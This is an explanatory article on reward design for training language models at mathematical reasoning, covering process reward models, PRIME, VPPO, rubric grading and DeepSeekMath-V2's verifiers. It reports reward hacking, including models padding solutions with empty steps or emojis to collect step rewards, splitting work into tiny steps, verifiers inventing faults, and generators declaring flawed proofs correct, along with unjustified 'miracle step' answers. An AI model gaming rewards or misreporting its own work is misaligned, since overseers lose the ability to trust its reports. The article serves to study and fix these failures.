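The sign error in r + s = −6 has little effect on the final answer, while the quadratic formula is valid but leaves more algebra to get wrong. The soft label therefore gives the invalid step a higher score than the valid one, and the hard label gives both the same score. Both labels measure the chance of reaching a right answer from that step, not whether the step is valid.

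More continuations can make the hard label less accurate. If each continuation has a 10% chance of recovering from a mistake, the faulty step gets a 1 about 34% of the time with four continuations and 57% with eight. In a check against 160 hand-labelled steps from GSM8K, hard labels were right 86% of the time with four continuations and less often with more. Difficult problems produce the opposite error, since a valid step from which only 1% of continuations succeed gets a 0 about 92% of the time with eight continuations.

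The labels were still useful for training. With a reward after every step, Mistral-7B's accuracy rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. With a reward model that scored only the complete solution, it rose to 81.8% and 31.3%. Both rewards came from models' estimates, so the experiment doesn't compare step rewards with a simple check of the final answer.

A concept affects these labels only through the completer's success with it, so a more reliable template would get the higher soft label.

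### Empty steps that earned reward

A different group from the one behind CORE, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), did make that comparison in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with PPO, using either an outcome reward alone or an outcome reward plus scores from a process reward model. They produced the process reward model's training labels in nearly the same way as Math-Shepherd.

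| Reward | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.90% |
| Outcome reward | 30.58% |
| Outcome reward + step scores | 11.16% |
| Outcome reward + step scores, with both fixes below | 31.44% |

The 11.16% figure comes from the first pass through the data, because accuracy got even worse later. The model had learned to write many short steps that earned high scores but did nothing to solve the problem, which researchers call reward hacking. When asked for the tenth term of a sequence, it wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Find known numbers", which scored 0.98 and 0.97. Eventually its steps contained a single word or an emoji.

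A right answer added 5 to the reward and each step added its score, so six empty steps at 0.9 added 5.4, more than solving the problem did. The high scores make sense given how the labels were made. "Understand pattern" does not reduce the chance of reaching the right answer, so a completer that can solve the problem will give it a good label.

One of the fixes, Clip, subtracts a threshold from each score and caps the result at zero, so extra steps can no longer add reward. The other, Delta, gives each step its own score minus the next step's, except that the second-to-last step gets its full score and the last step gets nothing. If the first three of four steps score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the total is 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.9, which is the first step's score, and adding more steps after the first would not change it. The fixes removed the damage, but they improved on the outcome reward by less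 than one point.

The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes a method called PURE that scores a solution by its lowest step score instead of the sum. Step scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9 then count as 0.2, and adding five empty steps scored at 0.9 does not change the result.

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, estimate h, the probability that a step is where the reasoning first goes wrong, and reward the step with log(1 − h). This is never positive, so padding can't raise the total, but a model might learn to skip steps to avoid lowering it. The rewards add up to the log of the estimated probability that the whole solution is right. In their experiments, rewards from some older scorers kept rising while accuracy fell. Training with their reward matched the accuracy of training with the correct answers, without using those answers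 during reinforcement learning. Neither method identifies which concept a step uses.

### DeepSeek's objections

DeepSeek-AI decided against process reward models for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. Its developers wrote that it is hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. They added that automatic labels may be poor and that human labeling doesn't scale. They also expected a process reward model to lead to reward hacking, and retraining it would take more computing power and complicate the system. They agreed that such models are good at ranking finished solutions, but found the benefit in large-scale training too small to justify the extra computation.

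*Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) tested scoring steps with a language model as judge, with rules that match intermediate values, and with measures of the model's uncertainty. None of these methods helped at any of the three model sizes or on either of the two datasets tested. A plausible signal for linear algebra also looked very different from one for logical inference.

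Since early 2025, the main advances have been cheaper labels and rewards that are harder to exploit.

### PRIME: step scores from final answers

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, avoid step labels altogether. Their method, PRIME, gives a score to every token, so nobody has to decide where a step begins. The score compares two language models, a reward model and a fixed reference:

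token score = β × log(probability under the reward model / probability under the reference)

with β = 0.05. The sum of a rollout's token scores serves as a prediction of whether its answer is right, and training adjusts the reward model to improve that prediction. The only labels it needs are right and wrong answers.

Suppose a rollout on the roots problem contains rs = −4, which leads to the wrong answer. If the reward model gives the minus sign a probability of 0.1 and the reference gives it 0.3, the token scores 0.05 × ln(1/3), or about −0.055. The minus sign in r + s = −6 would probably not receive such a penalty, since solutions with that error often still reach the correct answer, 28.

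PRIME combines two parts to get a token's advantage. The first uses the scores from that token onwards, relative to the other rollouts. The second is an ordinary outcome advantage, calculated with RLOO, a relative of GRPO that subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts. If two of four answers are right, each right answer gets an outcome advantage of 1 − 1/3 = +0.67 and each wrong one gets 0 − 2/3 = −0.67.

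Cui and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B to imitate 230,000 worked solutions, then compared PRIME with RLOO using only an outcome reward. PRIME reached the same training reward in 40% of the steps, a reported 2.5-fold gain in efficiency, and its training reward ended 6.9% higher. The 6.9% is a gain in reward on the training problems, which included programming as well as mathematics, although the paper's introduction presents it as better performance on challenging mathematics problems.

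| Test, after 240 steps | Outcome reward | PRIME |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| AMC | 47.0 | 50.6 |
| MATH-500 | 73.2 | 78.2 |
| Minerva | 36.4 | 39.3 |
| OlympiadBench | 35.4 | 40.3 |
| LeetCode (programming) | 28.3 | 31.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 26.7 | 27.5 |

The paper gives averages of 36.9 and 41.0, but the seven outcome-reward scores average 38.1. Unless one of those scores is a misprint, the gain is 2.9 points, not 4.1. With GRPO, PRIME added 1.7 points.

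PRIME also responds to DeepSeek's worry about reward hacking. When the researchers kept a pretrained reward model fixed, it became less accurate as the solver's writing changed. When they updated it on the solver's latest rollouts, which requires no new human labels, its accuracy rose.

A reward model trained only on final answers can improve on rewarding final answers directly. It doesn't add information about any single problem, but it can apply what it has learned from others. If a kind of line often precedes wrong answers, PRIME can penalise it even in a rollout whose final answer is right. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which introduced this kind of scorer, reports that adding step-level labels did not improve it.

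Likewise, words that introduce a concept such as Vieta's formulas score well if they tend to precede right answers, and so do words that introduce a successful template.

### Crediting the steps before the first error

In January 2026, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, proposed using a process reward model only to find the first mistake in a rollout with a wrong answer. They argue that this has a clear right answer, while nobody knows what a score of 0.7 for a step should mean. Their method, VPPO, gives each token a value:

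- 1 if the rollout's answer is right
- α = 0.5 if the answer is wrong but the token belongs to the credited part before the first error
- 0 otherwise

It then averages these values within each rollout, averages the results over the group, and subtracts this mean from each token's value. Unlike GRPO, it does not divide by the standard deviation.

The table shows groups of eight rollouts, assuming the first 40% of every wrong rollout earns credit. A wrong rollout then averages 0.2, so a group with two right answers has a mean of (2 × 1 + 6 × 0.2)/8 = 0.4.

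| Right answers | Tokens | GRPO | VPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 8 | in right rollouts | +1.73 | +0.6 |
| 2 of 8 | credited, in wrong rollouts | −0.58 | +0.1 |
| 2 of 8 | the rest of wrong rollouts | −0.58 | −0.4 |
| 0 of 8 | credited | 0 | +0.3 |
| 0 of 8 | the rest | 0 | −0.2 |
| 6 of 8 | credited, in wrong rollouts | −1.73 | −0.3 |

VPPO can therefore learn from a problem on which every rollout fails. On easy problems, it still penalises good openings, as in the example with six right answers. For stronger models, Liu and colleagues recommend setting these negative values to zero.

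To find the first error, Liu and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and took the first step that scored below 0.8. On 1,700 wrong-answer solutions from ProcessBench, this method identified the first error 63.2% of the time, chose an earlier step 25.0% of the time and a later one 7.3%. In the remaining cases it found no error. They regard only the late detections as harmful, because these reward a mistake. An early detection penalises some valid steps, but GRPO would have penalised them anyway.

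The experiments used three models, trained on MATH problems and tested on eight benchmarks. Two of the baselines also use step judgements but reduce them to one number per rollout. "Mixed" averages the step scores and adds the outcome reward, and "RTS" gives wrong rollouts partial credit based on their share of correct steps.

| Model | Untrained | GRPO | Mixed | RTS | VPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
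| Qwen3-4B-Base | 20.2 | 33.7 | 31.8 | 32.4 | 35.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 16.8 | 36.6 | 35.2 | 35.0 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 37.1 | 42.9 | 39.8 | 43.1 | 44.8 |

VPPO beat GRPO by 1.4 to 1.9 points, but the gains are uneven, with one contest accounting for more than two thirds of the 8B model's improvement. VPPO's Pass@128 on two years of the AIME was also 2.5 to 6.6 points higher. Mixed did worse than GRPO on all three models, which suggests that it matters where in the solution the credit goes. The GSM8K experiment by Palandye and colleagues had left that question open.

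The model exploited VPPO too. When Liu and colleagues credited everything before the first error, the model split its work into many tiny steps, so more of its text counted as correct before the step that failed. They now give no credit for a stretch of text just before the error, equal in length to the prompt, and the number of steps stays much lower.

### Whether good openings are worth saving

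Liu and colleagues found at least one correct step in 88% of 3,000 wrong rollouts. They also restarted a model from the good openings of its failed attempts on the 2025 AIME. On eight of the 30 problems, a restart succeeded where all 32 complete attempts had failed. The reverse happened on only one problem.

That comparison favours the restarts because the model made 32 new attempts from each opening, so a problem with 32 failures could get 1,024 more attempts. Even if the openings don't help, a model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts has a 15% chance of solving it in 32 attempts and a 99% chance in 1,024.

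They also prove that this kind of credit can exponentially reduce the number of samples needed. In their model, each of H steps offers two choices, and only one sequence of choices is right. Learning takes on the order of 2^H/H rollouts with an outcome reward, but about H, up to logarithmic factors, with credit for correct opening steps. The proof assumes a perfect error detector. The model also has only one correct path, so it doesn't include a choice between concepts.

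One of their examples does involve such a choice. The problem asks for the limit of (eˣ − cos x − x)/x² as x approaches 0. One rollout used L'Hôpital's rule, which replaces the numerator and denominator by their derivatives, and got the right answer, 1. Another used Taylor series and expanded eˣ and cos x correctly, but combined the terms wrongly and got 3/2. GRPO would discourage the whole second attempt, whereas VPPO credits its opening, so the model may keep a good method that it carried out badly.

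This could help with the case that looked most worrying for outcome rewards, where the concept succeeds 80% of the time and the template 95%. Suppose that failures with the concept always follow a valid opening, while failures with the template start with an invalid step. By a calculation that is not in the paper, the concept's opening then has an average value of 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9 before VPPO subtracts the group mean, compared with 0.95 for the template's. The gap shrinks from 0.15 to 0.05, so training still favours the template, but much less strongly. Any other valid opening would also get 0.5 when the solution later fails, including the start of a list of a hundred numbers.

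### Learning to check steps from outcome labels

Two papers from September 2026 make it harder to separate outcome supervision from process supervision. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) trained a model to check solutions rather than write them. Their method, TIPS, gives the model a problem and a proposed solution. The model reasons in writing, labels each step as valid or not, and predicts whether the solution is right. It receives a reward of 1 if that prediction is correct and 0 otherwise, and nobody scores its step labels.

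The step labels improved anyway. The table gives scores on ProcessBench, where a checker must find the first wrong step or recognise that there is none. F1 is the harmonic mean of the checker's accuracy on solutions with errors and its accuracy on solutions without them.

| Checker | Labels used in training | Omni-MATH problems | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B model trained on Math-Shepherd data | continuations | 7.7 | 28.9 |
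| EurusPRM-Stage1, from the PRIME project | outcomes | 17.5 | 34.5 |
| 7B model trained on PRM800K | human steps | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | none for this task | 59.4 | 60.3 |
| The same model after TIPS | 3,200 outcomes | 80.0 | 85.2 |
| o1-mini | none for this task | 82.4 | 87.9 |

Fan and colleagues' explanation is that checking the steps helps a model predict the outcome, so GRPO reinforces careful checking. Uesato and colleagues saw something similar in 2022 with their outcome-trained reward model. The starting model also matters, since it could already find many errors before TIPS.

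They support the explanation with a lower bound on how much the model's written thoughts reveal about the validity of the steps:

information about steps ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(P) − H(D | Y, R)

H(D | R) is the uncertainty about the outcome D given R, the model's internal representation before it starts to think. P is how often the final prediction is wrong, and H_b, the binary entropy function, converts this error rate into bits. H(D | Y, R) is the uncertainty about the outcome given both R and Y, which records which steps were valid. If H(D | R) is 0.9 bits, P is 5% and H(D | Y, R) is 0.1 bits, the thoughts must carry at least 0.9 − 0.29 − 0.1 = 0.51 bits about which steps were valid.

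The guarantee disappears if false positives are common, because the outcome then depends less on whether the steps are valid. With 0.7 bits left over instead of 0.1, the bound falls below zero. Yet TIPS scored 80.0 on the Omni-MATH problems in ProcessBench, where false positives are very common. A model can evidently learn more about validity from outcome labels than the bound guarantees, at least if it already checks steps fairly well.

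Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, combine both kinds of label. They object to treating everything after the first error as wrong, because current models often notice and correct their mistakes. For each step, their reward model estimates a break probability, that sound reasoning becomes unsound, and a repair probability, that the step fixes an earlier error:

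P(sound after step) = P(sound before) × (1 − break) + P(unsound before) × repair

Suppose a solution has a 0.95 chance of being sound before the model writes r + s = −6. If that step has a break probability of 0.8 and a repair probability of 0, the chance falls to 0.95 × 0.2, or 0.19. If the next line corrects the sum to 6, with a break probability of 0 and a repair probability of 0.9, the chance rises to 0.19 + 0.81 × 0.9, or about 0.92.

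Step labels train these estimates directly. An outcome label applies only to the end of a solution, but it adjusts the estimates too, because the final probability depends on every break and repair. Gan and colleagues used a random fifth of PRM800K and three times as many examples with outcome labels. They report average improvements over Qwen2.5-Math-PRM of 5.6% in guiding a search through partial solutions and 2.1% in reinforcement learning.

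An outcome label could train this model to leave r + s = −6 uncorrected, because the final answer is still right. To reduce such cases, the researchers took their outcome labels from a collection that a language model had filtered. Even with perfect labels, both September methods judge only whether the reasoning is sound, not which concept it uses.

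## Correct answers without a derivation: grading solutions against a rubric

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025, revised 2026), Mang, Chen and colleagues gave each solution one score for its complete reasoning to reduce false positives.

The opening example comes from Qwen3-4B-Base after training with an outcome reward. The problem asks for two functions, f and g, that satisfy an equation for every n. After two failed attempts, the model writes the correct functions, f(n) = n and g(n) = 1, without deriving them. It checks them for n = 1 and declares that they are the solution for all n. It then miscalculates f²(n), which here means f(f(n)), as n² instead of n, but this doesn't change the answer, so the solution receives an outcome reward of 1.

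### Six kinds of false positive

Mang and colleagues collected four solutions from this model for each of 170 problems from AIME 2024, MATH-500, AMC 2023 and OlympiadBench. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a list of the ways flawed reasoning had led to right answers. Four human annotators then classified the solutions and helped refine the list.

| Kind of flaw | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Dividing by x without checking that x isn't 0, when x turns out to be 2 | 34 |
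| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralisation | Testing n = 1, 2 and 3, then concluding that n² + n is always even | 21 |
| Miracle steps | Writing x = 1003 after some confused steps, with no justification | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to give the maximum area | 18 |
| Outcome irrelevance | Finding −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

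Some of these flaws are more serious than others. Many examiners would deduct little for the unchecked division, which belongs to the largest category. Neglected preconditions and unverified assumptions come closest to a failure to use concepts correctly, because they include applying a rule or theorem without checking that its conditions hold.

According to a later table, the annotators found flaws in 152 of this model's 403 right answers (38%), although the six categories add up to only 131. The rate depends heavily on the problems. For this model and the rubric-trained one combined, it was 14% on MATH-500 and 53% on OlympiadBench.

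### Remembered answers or good guesses

Mang and colleagues suspect that a miracle step occurs when the model has memorized the answer but can't derive it. To test this, they made the model answer without any reasoning and listed its 64 most likely answers. The list included the right answer for 83% of the miracle-step cases and 63% of the other false positives.

They call this a correlation, not proof of a cause, because they don't have full records of the training data. The gap has other possible explanations. A list of 64 different answers could contain every whole number from 0 to 63, so the right answer may be on it only because it is a small number. Problems with small answers might also produce more miracle steps, since a model that can't derive the answer has a better chance of guessing it. And if the probe used the 21 miracle-step solutions in the table, the difference between 83%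 and 63% is about four solutions.

Recall is still plausible because Wu and colleagues found contamination in an older Qwen model. A better test would compare miracle steps with other false positives on problems whose answers are equally easy to guess.

### How the rubric reward works

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a 10-point marking scheme, or rubric, for each training problem. The instructions it received include a sample rubric for proving that the points (0, 0), (4, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 4) form a square. A solution earns about 1 point for stating a goal and strategy, 6 for establishing the necessary properties and 3 for connecting them to the conclusion. Showing only that the four sides are equal doesn't earn full marks, because the figure could still be a rhombus that isn't a square.

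The rubrics must accept any valid method. In the roots problem, a solution that uses the quadratic formula should therefore score as high as one that uses Vieta's formulas, so rubric grading is not a concept reward. However, a rubric can require the solution to check a theorem's conditions, which a program that compares intermediate numbers cannot do.

Gemini then used the rubrics to score solutions, some by the outcome-trained model and some by Gemini itself. Mang and colleagues trained a copy of Qwen3-4B-Base to imitate this grading. The grader reads the problem, the rubric and a solution, writes an analysis, and gives a score from 0 to 10. They improved it further with reinforcement learning, using the reward

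R = 1 − |grader's score − Gemini's score| / 10

If the grader gives 7 points where Gemini gave 9, it earns 0.8.

They compared three ways to detect false positives. F1 combines the share of flagged solutions that are flawed with the share of flawed solutions that the checker flags.

| Checker | F1 |
|---|---|
| ReasonFlux-PRM-7B, which scores steps | 0.381 |
| Qwen3-4B, with a list of the six flaws in its prompt | 0.549 |
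| The 4B rubric grader | 0.693 |

The rubric grader had two advantages, a rubric for each problem and training on Gemini's scores, so the table doesn't show that grading whole solutions is inherently better than scoring steps. Its scores do track soundness. Among solutions with correct answers, 98.2% of those that scored 0 were false positives, compared with 17.6% of those that scored 10, so some flawed solutions still earn the full reward.

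### Large gains over many tries, smaller ones on a single try

Mang and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-4B-Base with PPO for 200 steps on about 9,000 problems, with eight rollouts per problem. One copy received the outcome reward, and the other received the rubric grader's score, scaled from 0 to 1.

Gemini 2.5 Pro also judged the reasoning at test time. The resulting metric, Verified Pass@k, works like Wen and colleagues' CoT-Pass@K. The table gives the results on AIME 2024. The Pass@1024 figures are derived from the gaps the paper reports.

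| Measure | Outcome reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1024 | 57.9% | 83.9% |
| Verified Pass@1024 | 26.7% | 62.6% |
| Gap (points) | 31.2 | 21.3 |

The exam has 30 problems, so the verified gain is about 11 problems. Much of that gain came with a large rise in ordinary Pass@1024, which means the rubric-trained model found correct answers to more problems as well as explaining the same answers better.

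The paper reports that the rubric-trained model led on all four benchmarks at every small value of k, the number of tries, but it shows these results only as curves. The human labels give a rough idea of the gain on a single try.

| Human labels, four benchmarks | Outcome reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 403 | 457 |
| With sound reasoning | 251 | 304 |
| With flawed reasoning | 152 | 153 |
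| Flawed share of right answers | 38% | 33% |

Annotators graded four solutions to each of the 165 problems that remained after exclusions. Training with the rubric reward raised accuracy from 61% to 69% and the share of solutions that were both correct and sound from 38% to 46%. The share of false positives, solutions with a correct answer but unsound reasoning, stayed at 23%.

A gain of eight points is useful but much smaller than the headline gain of 36. The benchmarks differ, and allowing many tries also magnifies small differences in the models' success rates.

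### Fewer miracles, more slips

The mix of flaws also changed, according to Gemini's labels on the benchmark solutions.

| Kind of flaw | Outcome reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| Miracle steps | 175 | 50 |
| Neglected preconditions | 232 | 113 |
| Unverified assumptions | 213 | 167 |
| Outcome irrelevance | 67 | 118 |

Mang and colleagues attribute the rise in harmless errors to longer solutions. A model that writes out more steps and checks has more chances to make mistakes that don't affect the answer.

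One of their examples shows both kinds of change. A process reflects a point in the x-axis, moves it up by 2, and reflects it in the y-axis. After six applications, the point is at (−7, −1), and the question asks where it started. The outcome-trained model tried to work backwards but counted each of the three moves as a whole application, so it undid the process twice instead of six times. It still got the right answer because two applications always return a point to its original position.

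The rubric-trained model combined the moves into one formula, T(x, y) = (−x, −y + 2), and found that applying it twice changes nothing, which makes the problem easy. Six applications therefore leave the point at (−7, −1). While checking its answer, the model once wrote (7, 1) instead of (7, 3), so Gemini counted this solution as a false positive too.

The 71% drop in miracle steps is probably an overestimate, because the counts leave out flawed solutions that Gemini gave full marks under the rubric. Mang and colleagues excluded these because a rubric reward couldn't have corrected them. But the rubric-trained model had learned to earn high rubric scores, so the exclusion may have removed more of its flawed solutions than of the outcome-trained model's. In the sample that people checked, which didn't exclude such solutions, Gemini found flaws in 46% of the outcome-trained model's right answers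 and 45% of the rubric-trained model's.

### How much came from Gemini

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the rubrics, supplied the scores that trained the grader, and judged the final solutions. Comparing its judgments with human labels gives little sign that it favored solutions written to its own standards. Of the solutions that people considered sound, Gemini rejected about 17% of those from the rubric-trained model and 16% of those from the outcome-trained model. Of the flawed solutions, it approved 1 of 153 from the rubric-trained model and 8 of 152 from the outcome-trained model.

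The training comparison has a bigger problem, because the rubric reward contained knowledge from a much stronger model. For example, the sample rubric for the square includes the correct side length, 4. As in the GSM8K experiment by Palandye and colleagues, this extra information could raise accuracy even if the solver learned nothing about rigour.

The experiment therefore shows that the combination of rubrics and Gemini's scores worked better than final answers alone. To separate the form of the reward from the strength of the teacher, researchers could have Qwen3-4B write the rubrics and score the solutions itself. They could also give the outcome-trained model Gemini's help in another form, such as by first training it to imitate Gemini's solutions.

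The main comparison also leaves out the untrained model, so it can't show that the outcome reward caused the false positives. Wen and colleagues found that the share of right answers with sound reasoning, as graded by their judge, rose during answer-only training. A reward that produces fewer sound solutions than a rubric may still produce more than no training.

### The gap in DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ

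In *Right Is Not Enough* (June 2025), Guo, Yang and colleagues reported an even higher rate of flawed reasoning in larger models. They gave olympiad-style problems to DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, both trained partly with outcome rewards. Mathematics graduate students with competition experience reviewed the solutions in three rounds, with a different reviewer each time. The figures below cover the 146 problems that ask for an answer rather than a proof.

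| Source | Problems | Right answers | Right answers with sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese olympiad, preliminary round | 59 | 52 | 28 (53.8%) |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | 31 | 13 | 0 |
| OpenMathReasoning, a training collection | 56 | 52 | 30 (57.7%) |
| Total | 146 | 117 | 58 (49.6%) |

Overall, 80.1% of the answers were right, but only 39.7% of the solutions had sound reasoning. The results on International Mathematical Olympiad problems are the most striking, though their answers are often much easier to guess than to prove. Of all the flawed solutions in the dataset, 59.8% mainly contained logical fallacies and 34.1% relied on guessing.

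The paper's text wrongly gives 57.7% as the share of sampled OpenMathReasoning solutions that are flawed. In its table, 57.7% is the share of right answers with sound reasoning.

Guo and colleagues blame outcome rewards, but they didn't test an untrained model or one trained with a process reward. They also graded strictly, failing a solution if any step had a logical gap. The solutions averaged only about five steps, so the models may have left out some reasoning when writing them up.

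More specific instructions also helped automatic checkers. When QwQ-32B judged whole solutions, its F1 for finding flawed ones was 52.9%. Giving it a list of error types raised this to 66.7%, and having it also check each step separately raised it to 74.3%. Most of the solutions were flawed, which makes high scores easier to get. A checker that rejected every solution to the 146 answer-finding problems would score 75%.

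### Newer models

Better models make fewer of these mistakes but still make some. Mang and colleagues chose 32 questions on which their outcome-trained model had reached the right answer only through flawed reasoning, then gave them to four leading 2025 models. Human annotators found flaws in the reasoning behind 4 of 29 right answers from GPT-5, 8 of 27 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 from Claude Sonnet 4 and 12 of 25 from o4-mini. The researchers picked questions prone to false positives, so these rates are not typical. o4-mini also tended to leave out steps, which made its solutions harder to assess.

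One question asks how many pairs of positive numbers satisfy (1 + 2a)(2 + 2b)(2a + b) = 32ab. The natural concept is the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, x + y ≥ 2√(xy). Applying it to each bracket shows that the left side is at least 32ab, with equality only when a = 1/2 and b = 1. Claude found this pair by trial, failed to find another, and concluded that there was only one. The answer is right, but a few failed attempts don't rule out a second pair.

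The best figures for models released in 2026 come from *Right Answer, Wrong Method* by Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026). They looked for solutions that used guessing, searching or another shortcut in place of the step the problem was meant to test. The table covers nine of their eleven models on difficult problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. It includes GPT-4.1, from 2025, as a weaker reference.

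| Model | Right answers | Share of right answers reached by a shortcut | Right without a shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 45.6% | 17.8% | 37.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.4% | 19.5% | 30.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 21.2% | 33.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 23.7% | 26.0% |
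| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.7% | 23.9% | 34.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

Shortcuts were far more common on harder problems. In mathematics, they appeared in 0.5% of solutions to easy problems, 38.3% at competition level and 41.3% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. These figures include both right and wrong answers.

A shortcut in this sense isn't always a false positive. In the paper's example, a model had to find six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. It took the sixth root of the product to estimate their size, tested nearby numbers for primality, and multiplied candidates until the product matched. The match proves that the six primes are correct, because every whole number has only one prime factorisation. Ren and colleagues object that this search avoids the intended number theory, but the method is valid, much like counting by a complete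 list instead of by inclusion–exclusion.

The rates also depend on a panel of three language models, which agreed with human experts on about 75% of a set of labelled solutions. The panel missed 39% of the shortcuts that experts had confirmed and wrongly flagged 17% of the other solutions. Ren and colleagues conclude that their figures are lower bounds, but this doesn't follow for models that rarely take shortcuts. If 10% of a model's solutions used one, a panel with these error rates would flag about 21%. The panel flagged only 2.2% of solutions to easy problems, so its false-positive rate must be lower there. The true rates on hard problems could be higher or lower than reported. Gemini 3.1 Pro also had a small advantage because it belonged to the panel and didn't judge its own solutions, so both of the other judges had to agree before a solution counted as a shortcut.

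These models differ in much more than their rewards, so the table can't show whether outcome rewards caused the shortcuts. But an experiment by Ren and colleagues suggests that models sometimes take a shortcut when they could have derived the answer. They told models to show that their answer was the only possible one, and allowed them to give up if they couldn't. On competition mathematics, the share of solutions that were right without a shortcut rose from 51.9% to 56.2%. On a harder set of problems, their strictest instruction lowered that share from 41.2% to 35.2%, and the models gave up on 27.3% of the problems.

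## Grading whole proofs: DeepSeekMath-V2 and the systems that followed

Many mathematics problems have no final answer to check. If a problem asks for a proof that √2 is irrational, the conclusion is already in the question, so an outcome reward would go to any text that ends by repeating it. Even when an olympiad problem has a final answer, finding it may be easier than proving it. Guo and colleagues found that none of the correct answers DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B gave to International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems were supported by sound reasoning. To train a model to write proofs, a developer has to reward the proof itself.

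*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, November 2025) describes how DeepSeek-AI graded whole proofs. Ten months earlier, the company had decided against process reward models for DeepSeek-R1, partly because steps are hard to define. DeepSeekMath-V2 avoids that problem by giving the whole proof one score. Mang and colleagues had graded solutions with numerical answers in a similar way, using a separate rubric for each problem. DeepSeek's grader uses the same general instructions for every problem and needs no reference solution.

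### A grader that could be right for the wrong reasons

The researchers collected 17,503 proof problems from the Art of Problem Solving website, favouring olympiads and team selection tests. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote proofs, and mathematical experts scored a sample of them. They gave 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to one with sound overall logic but minor errors or missing details, and 0 to one with a fatal error or gap.

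They then used reinforcement learning to train a verifier, a language model that reads a proof, lists its faults and gives it a score. If its output had the required format, the verifier earned

1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

This reward has a loophole, because a verifier can earn it with a false positive of its own, giving the right score but inventing the fault. Suppose the task is to prove that r² + s² = 28 in the roots problem, and a proof starts from r + s = −6. An expert gives it 0.5. A verifier that also gives 0.5, but blames the correct line rs = 4, still earns the full reward.

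To close the loophole, the researchers had experts score the verifier's analyses too, and trained a second checker, the meta-verifier, on these scores. It checks whether the faults listed in an analysis exist and whether they justify the score the verifier gave the proof. The researchers then multiplied the verifier's old reward by the meta-verifier's score, so an analysis that the meta-verifier scores at 0 gets no reward. On held-out proofs, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's proof scores stayed as accurate as before.

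This is a small comparison of outcome and process reward, with grading as the task. The first reward depended only on the verifier's final score. It left some unsound analysis, though not much, since the analyses already averaged 0.85, and the accuracy of the scores did not reveal it. Fan and colleagues likewise found that a model can learn to check steps fairly well when only its final verdict is rewarded.

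The figure of 0.96 may be too high, though, because the meta-verifier both measured the improvement and supplied the reward for it. The verifier may partly have learned to write what the meta-verifier scores highly. The meta-verifier could also be rewarded despite giving bad reasons, because its own reward depended on the quality score and not on the reasons. This may matter less in practice, since checking a listed fault is easier than finding one, as Shao, Luo and colleagues note.

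### Paying a model to admit its mistakes

The next step was to train the proof generator, the model that writes the proofs. When the researchers asked it to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to declare the proof correct even if the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore made the assessment part of the reward:

R = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (1 − |own score − proof score|) × quality of self-assessment

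The verifier gives the proof score, and a meta-verification score between 0 and 1 measures the quality of the self-assessment. In the table, the meta-verification score is always set to 1. This favors a model that overlooks a flaw, so the rewards shown for denying flaws are upper limits.

| Verifier's score | Model's score for its own proof | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.76 + 0.24 | 1.00 |
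| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.38 + 0.24 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.38 + 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 + 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 + 0 | 0 |

A fatally flawed proof receives a reward of 0.24 if the model reports the flaw and 0 if it reports none. A correct proof still receives much more, so the model does best by finding and fixing its mistakes before it finishes.

The difference of 0.24 can have a large effect in GRPO, which the researchers used for training. If all eight proofs of a hard problem are worthless but two come with an honest assessment, the standard formula gives those two an advantage of +1.73, the same as two right answers among eight would get under an outcome reward. The model can therefore still learn to recognise failure from problems that are too hard for it.

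The formula rewards agreement with the verifier, which can differ from honesty. If the verifier misses a fatal flaw and gives the proof 1, a model that points out the flaw and scores itself 0 earns 0.76, while a model that doesn't mention it and scores itself 1 earns up to 1. The scheme therefore needs a verifier that remains better than the generator at finding flaws.

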